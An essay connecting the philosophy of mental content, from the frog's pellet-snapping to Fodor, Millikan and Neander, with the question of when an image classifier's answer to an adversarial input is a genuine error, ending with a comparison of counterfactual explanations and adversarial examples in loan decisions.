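Suppose a skateboard shop prints a stop sign on its awning because the owner likes the look. A self-driving car brakes for it, and a cyclist runs into the back of the car. Now suppose she printed the sign instead to make cars stop so that passengers would look in her window.

| Question | Printed for decoration | Printed to stop cars |
|---|---|---|
| Should the carmaker fix the fault? | Yes | Yes |
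| In Britain, can the cyclist claim from the insurer if nobody had to monitor the car? | Yes | Yes |
| Could a US prosecutor call it hacking? | No, because she didn't mean to do any damage | Only on a broad reading of the law |
| Might the shop owner have to pay? | Perhaps, if she was careless | More likely |

The intent test gives clear answers for these two owners. It works less well if the first owner learns after a month that cars keep stopping, notices that sales have gone up, and leaves the awning where it is. She didn't design it to cause a mistake, so by the wording of Article 15's example it still isn't an adversarial input. If she replaces the awning when it fades with an identical one to keep the cars stopping, the new awning is an adversarial input. The printer could also have suggested the stop sign to trick driverless cars without telling her why, so that the input's designer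 and the person displaying it had different intentions.

Courts regularly decide what people knew and meant, and they can question the owner and the printer. An engineer investigating the braking has the car's recordings and software logs, which show the awning but not what the owner intended by it. Britain's draft safety principles of June 2026 would avoid this difficulty by requiring a self-driving vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, who would drive past the awning whatever the owner intended.

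## The frog that snaps at pellets, and when a representation is wrong

Even if we can't find out what the shop owner intended, we can still ask whether the car misidentified the awning. Long before image recognizers worked well, philosophers argued about a similar question, using a frog as their standard example.

A frog surrounded by food will starve if none of the food moves, but it leaps at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, remark that any small moving object can fool it. A frog will probably snap at a small dark pellet flicked past it. It may have mistaken the pellet for a fly, or its eye may have correctly signaled a small, dark, moving thing, which the pellet is.

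Lettvin and colleagues recorded signals from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve, which runs from the eye to the brain. One kind of fibre fired for small dark objects but not for the straight edge of a large one. It stayed silent when the researchers waved a colour photograph of a frog's view of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It fired strongly when they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

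These experiments establish quite precisely what sets off the signal. Whether the signal means "fly" is a further question.

### If a signal means whatever causes it

Philosophers call a state that stands for something a representation, and what it stands for its content. The simplest theory of content is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a person who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the person's "cat" state, so by this theory the state represents paper as well as cats, and the person has made no mistake. The theory makes error impossible, because whatever causes a state is part of its content.

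The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. If both dogs and badly lit foxes set off the same state, why does it mean "dog" rather than "dog or fox"? This is called the disjunction problem because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction.

By the same reasoning, every image recognizer's answer would be correct. CLIP's "iPod" would mean "an iPod or a note with 'iPod' written on it", so it would be the right answer for the labelled apple. Every answer has some cause in the picture, so finding that cause can't by itself show that the answer was right.

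### Learning, and causes that depend on other causes

Fred Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge has the function of showing how full the tank is, even when the needle sticks. But functions can be ambiguous too. Dretske discussed ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. That looks like an error by the magnets if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

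In 1986, Dretske suggested that only learning removes the ambiguity. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of triggers that its state might mean instead. A frog with a single built-in way to detect prey would fail this condition, so its signal would have no definite content and snapping at a pellet would not be a mistake. The condition seems too strict, because it rules out errors by any sense that works from birth, and Dretske later stopped requiring it for content.

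Fodor objected that learning doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose a pupil is taught to respond to dogs, and then responds to a fox the day after the lessons end. The same fox would have caused the same response the day before, so the pupil may have learned "dog or fox". Appealing to the fact that the teacher meant dogs would explain the pupil's meaning by the teacher's, when the theory was supposed to explain where meaning comes from.

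Fodor's own theory, asymmetric dependence, has three conditions. A state means "dog" if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and dogs don't depend on those other causes in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at the present moment, so that it isn't just a matter of what came first.

Foxes set off the "dog" state only because dogs do, so the state is wrong when a fox sets it off. The frog's response to pellets doesn't seem to depend on flies in this way. If all flies turned white tomorrow, they might no longer set off the signal, but dark pellets still would. If the frog stopped responding to small, dark, moving things, however, neither flies nor pellets would set off the signal. On this theory, the signal therefore seems to mean "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog is right about the pellet.

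Even that result is uncertain, because an electrode in the optic nerve could presumably produce the signal whether or not the frog responded to dark things, which would violate the second condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this objection for brain states in general. The objection could mean that very few states meet Fodor's conditions.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

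Ruth Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system survived over generations because, often enough, there was food where the frog snapped. On Millikan's account, the signal therefore means "frog food", and it is wrong when a pellet triggers it. "Fly" would be too narrow, since an edible beetle feeds a frog just as well.

Critics say that this method produces overly detailed contents. An infected fly wouldn't have helped the frog's ancestors, and neither would a healthy one with a crow nearby, so the method seems to imply that the signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

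For Karen Neander, what the frog represents depends on what natural selection could have shaped its visual system to respond to. The system cannot detect whether something is nutritious, so evolution cannot have selected it for that ability. Evolution could select a response to small, dark, moving things, because these were often food. On Neander's account, the frog represents the pellet as a small, dark, moving thing, and it is right. The account still allows for mistakes, such as when a frog with damage to a brain region called the thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, which are not small, dark things moving past.

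Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, that separates the two accounts more sharply. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things set off. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account, the state means something like "fewer snorf this way". But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk eagerly towards it. Pietroski thinks they see red and may know nothing about snorf. That fits Neander's account, but Millikan accepts the odd result and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it.

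Fodor doubted that evolution could settle whether the frog represents "fly" or "small dark thing". If the two always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart pumps and thumps, but only the pumping kept animals alive, so pumping is its function. It doesn't help much with the frog, because detecting a small dark thing and swallowing something nutritious both helped frogs survive. Nicholas Agar therefore combines the two into "small, dark, moving food".

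| Account | What the frog's signal means | Is snapping at the pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Whatever causes it | No |
| Dretske in 1986 | Nothing definite, unless the frog can learn new ways to detect prey | No |
| Fodor | Small, dark, moving thing, if anything | No |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Yes |

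According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that none of the replies to Fodor's objection is convincing. David Papineau thinks there may be no definite answer about what a signal represents in an animal without separate beliefs and desires. That is plausible for frogs, and nobody needs the frog's signal to have an exact meaning, but people who rely on an image recognizer need to know what its answers mean.

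### What gives a classifier its function

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a device that blinks when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. Its makers trained it on two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without. The training ensures only that the device responds to some property S that most of the first pile have and most of the second pile lack. S may be too complicated for anyone to describe. If someone alters a photograph of a stop sign so that it loses S, the device doesn't blink. This is a misclassification "only if the system was really (for example) a stop sign detector", because an S detector would be correct not to blink.

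Cappelen and Dever use the example against people who would treat a recognizer's output as mere evidence without asking what it means. They argue that the meaning comes from facts outside the network, including its history. They also describe a program that gives a loan applicant a credit score of 550. Its makers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With other training, the same program could have estimated people's political affiliation, and the arithmetic alone doesn't show which of these a number is about.

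An account of what the frog represents can't legitimately appeal to a teacher's intentions. Classifiers, however, have makers and users with intentions, and a theory of classifiers doesn't have to explain where those intentions came from. But the makers' and users' intentions may differ. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that functions can come from learning and design as well as evolution. They add that a state's function also depends on the systems that use it. For a classifier, this suggests three possible sources of its function: the training labels, the designer's purpose and how the user uses it.

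Suppose a company trains a classifier on photographs of open food packages whose contents always match the writing on them. Somebody then photographs an open tin marked "Biscuits" that holds needles and thread, and the classifier outputs "biscuits".

| What fixes the function | What the answer is supposed to name | Verdict on "biscuits" |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Either the contents or the writing, since these always matched | Undecided |
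| Designer, who wants to help blind people find food | The contents | Wrong |
| User, who catalogues a collection of old tins | What the tin was made to hold | Right |

The undecided verdict is a case of underspecified training. It is also Fodor's objection again, with labels in place of evolution.

People do give instruments new functions, so the user's verdict is less generous than it may seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the height of mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure. The same column can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and a change in the weather might make it wrong in one use but right in the other.

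Millikan and Neander would probably also disagree about the classifier that recognized horses partly by a copyright tag. Training rewarded it for saying "horse" when the picture contained a horse, and people wanted it for that, so by Millikan's reasoning it makes a mistake when it calls a car with the tag a horse. Neander's reasoning depends on what training shaped the classifier to respond to, which included the tag. "Horse" would then mean something closer to "horse or tag", and the answer for the car would be correct. Neander offers the theory for the senses of animals, and this example suggests a good reason not to extend it to products, since counting that answer as correct doesn't help a buyer who wants a horse detector.

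### Information that nothing uses

Researchers in machine learning often use "representation" for any internal state that carries information about the input. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from two stricter senses. One requires that the rest of the system can use the information, and the other requires that it does. They argue that the weakest sense provides no principle for identifying a misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image reaches left for a cup on the right, although their visual system carries as much information about the cup as before. In this weakest sense, a state also has no single definite content. A cell in the visual cortex may simultaneously carry information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture.

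On the labelled apple, CLIP "knows" about the fruit in the second sense, but that doesn't settle whether it does in the third.

Landau and Keren argue that agreement between models also doesn't show what their internal states represent, or which responses would be errors. Two horse detectors that both rely on the copyright tag could agree almost perfectly. They are objecting to researchers who found that larger models increasingly treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, and who suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. A later analysis, which Landau and Keren also discuss, found that many of the similarities disappeared after correcting for the greater number of chance matches in larger models.

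### Patterns that come from the instrument

The debate over the invisible patterns that classifiers may detect in altered photographs has mostly treated them as either real or noise. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, adds that some may be artefacts, meaning regular patterns that an instrument produces when it interacts with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener wrongly concludes that the horn itself changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

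A closer comparison comes from mathematics. A signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1 can be approximated by adding up smooth waves:

(4/π) × (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …)

Near each jump, the sum overshoots and peaks at about 1.18 instead of 1. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of them removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but it is misleading about the signal's height. Buckner imagines a heartbeat recording in which the overshoot might help a doctor separate the phases of the rhythm, but could cause a serious mistake if someone used its height to set a pacemaker's voltage.

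So whether the overshoot counts as an error depends partly on what somebody wants from it. Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern because people can't see it. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell where most people have three, and can see real contrasts in bird feathers that look plain to us.

Buckner suggests looking for the same pattern with several methods, because an artefact of one method is less likely to appear in the others. Li and colleagues later did something close to this when they compared four ways of training a network, and their results are some evidence for artefacts. Buckner's idea fits the altered photographs well, but it remains a proposal until someone can say which choices in building a network produce which patterns.

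### Two ways to get a loan

When a computer refuses someone a loan, they may want to know what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. The search for that change is the same as the search for an adversarial example, so some researchers have treated the two as the same thing.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2021) separates the two by whether the classifier's answer to the changed input is wrong. Let f be the classifier, x the original input, x′ the changed input and d(x, x′) the distance between them.

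- x′ is an *alternative* if f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- x′ is a *counterfactual* if no other alternative is closer to x.
- x′ is *misclassified* if f(x′) differs from the true label of x′.
- x′ is *adversarial* if it is a misclassified alternative and d(x, x′) is less than a chosen limit ε.

Counterfactuals and adversarial examples can't be the same thing. Suppose a classifier labels every handwritten digit correctly. The nearest alternative to a picture of a 3 might be a similar-looking 9. That 9 is a counterfactual, and it helps explain where the classifier's boundary between 3s and 9s lies, but it isn't adversarial because the classifier labels it correctly.

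In Freiesleben's loan example, a bank's classifier has learned that people with more pets tend to repay. An honest explanation might be that the applicant needs €5,000 more in salary and one loan fewer. She could also get the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is the salary in thousands of euros, minus 5 for each open loan, plus 5 for each pet, and that the bank lends at 45 or above. She earns €35,000 and has one loan and one pet, so she scores 35.

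| What the form says | Score | Decision | Is "lend" right for someone with these figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €35,000, one loan, one pet | 35 | Refuse | No |
| €40,000, no loan, one pet | 45 | Lend | Yes |
| €35,000, one loan, three pets | 45 | Lend | No, because pets don't repay loans |

Both changes add 10 points, and the classifier cannot distinguish a good reason from a bad one. If the change is within the limit, the extra pets are adversarial because "lend" is the wrong answer for those figures.

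Freiesleben wants a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so this is a clear alternative to the intent test. A child who adds two pets to the form as a joke produces an adversarial input just as a fraudster does. The definition also excludes some fraud. If the applicant lies about her salary and her loan instead, the form matches the second row of the table, and "lend" is the right answer for those figures. She has cheated the bank, but the classifier made no error, just as a recognizer makes none when a vandal knocks down a stop sign.

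Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argued that the two kinds of example are formally equivalent. In their view, the difference is whether the changed quantities mean anything to people, as a salary does and a pixel doesn't. They point out that an attack that changes a single pixel explains nothing, even though the change is as small and easy to spot as a good explanation should be.

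This seems right about what makes an explanation useful, but it doesn't identify errors. The number of pets is meaningful, and the applicant can still use it to trick the bank. Freiesleben also cites researchers who produced understandable explanations for images, so we can't separate explanations from attacks by whether their inputs are meaningful.

Browne and Swift's harder objection is that when a bank lets a classifier decide who gets a loan, there is no independent truth outside that decision. If so, the last column of the table has no answers, and nothing on the form could be adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, which requires a true label. One can reply that repayment is a fact, but the bank observes it only for people it lends to. The definition works best for pictures such as handwritten digits, where people agree on the label. We can't apply it to the cat with elephant skin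 until someone says whether shape or texture determines the true label.

### Choosing the standard

The frog example is most useful for answering the excuse that a recognizer responded to something real. The pellet, the tag and the note on the apple were all real, but that doesn't settle whether the responses to them were correct. Calling a response an error requires a standard of correctness that isn't set by whatever caused the response.

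Experiments alone can't supply that standard. Lettvin and colleagues could have tested the frog with a thousand more objects without learning whether "fly" or "small dark thing" was the right translation. A biologist who studies how the eye works has good reason to prefer Neander's content, while one who wants to know why snapping helped frogs survive may prefer Millikan's, and they could both be right about the frog.

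The choice still has limits, because a frog that snaps at its own leg is mistaken whether its signal means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". If the company says its classifier is for identifying what a package holds, then whether "biscuits" is right depends only on what is in the tin, so choosing the purpose doesn't make the verdict a matter of taste.
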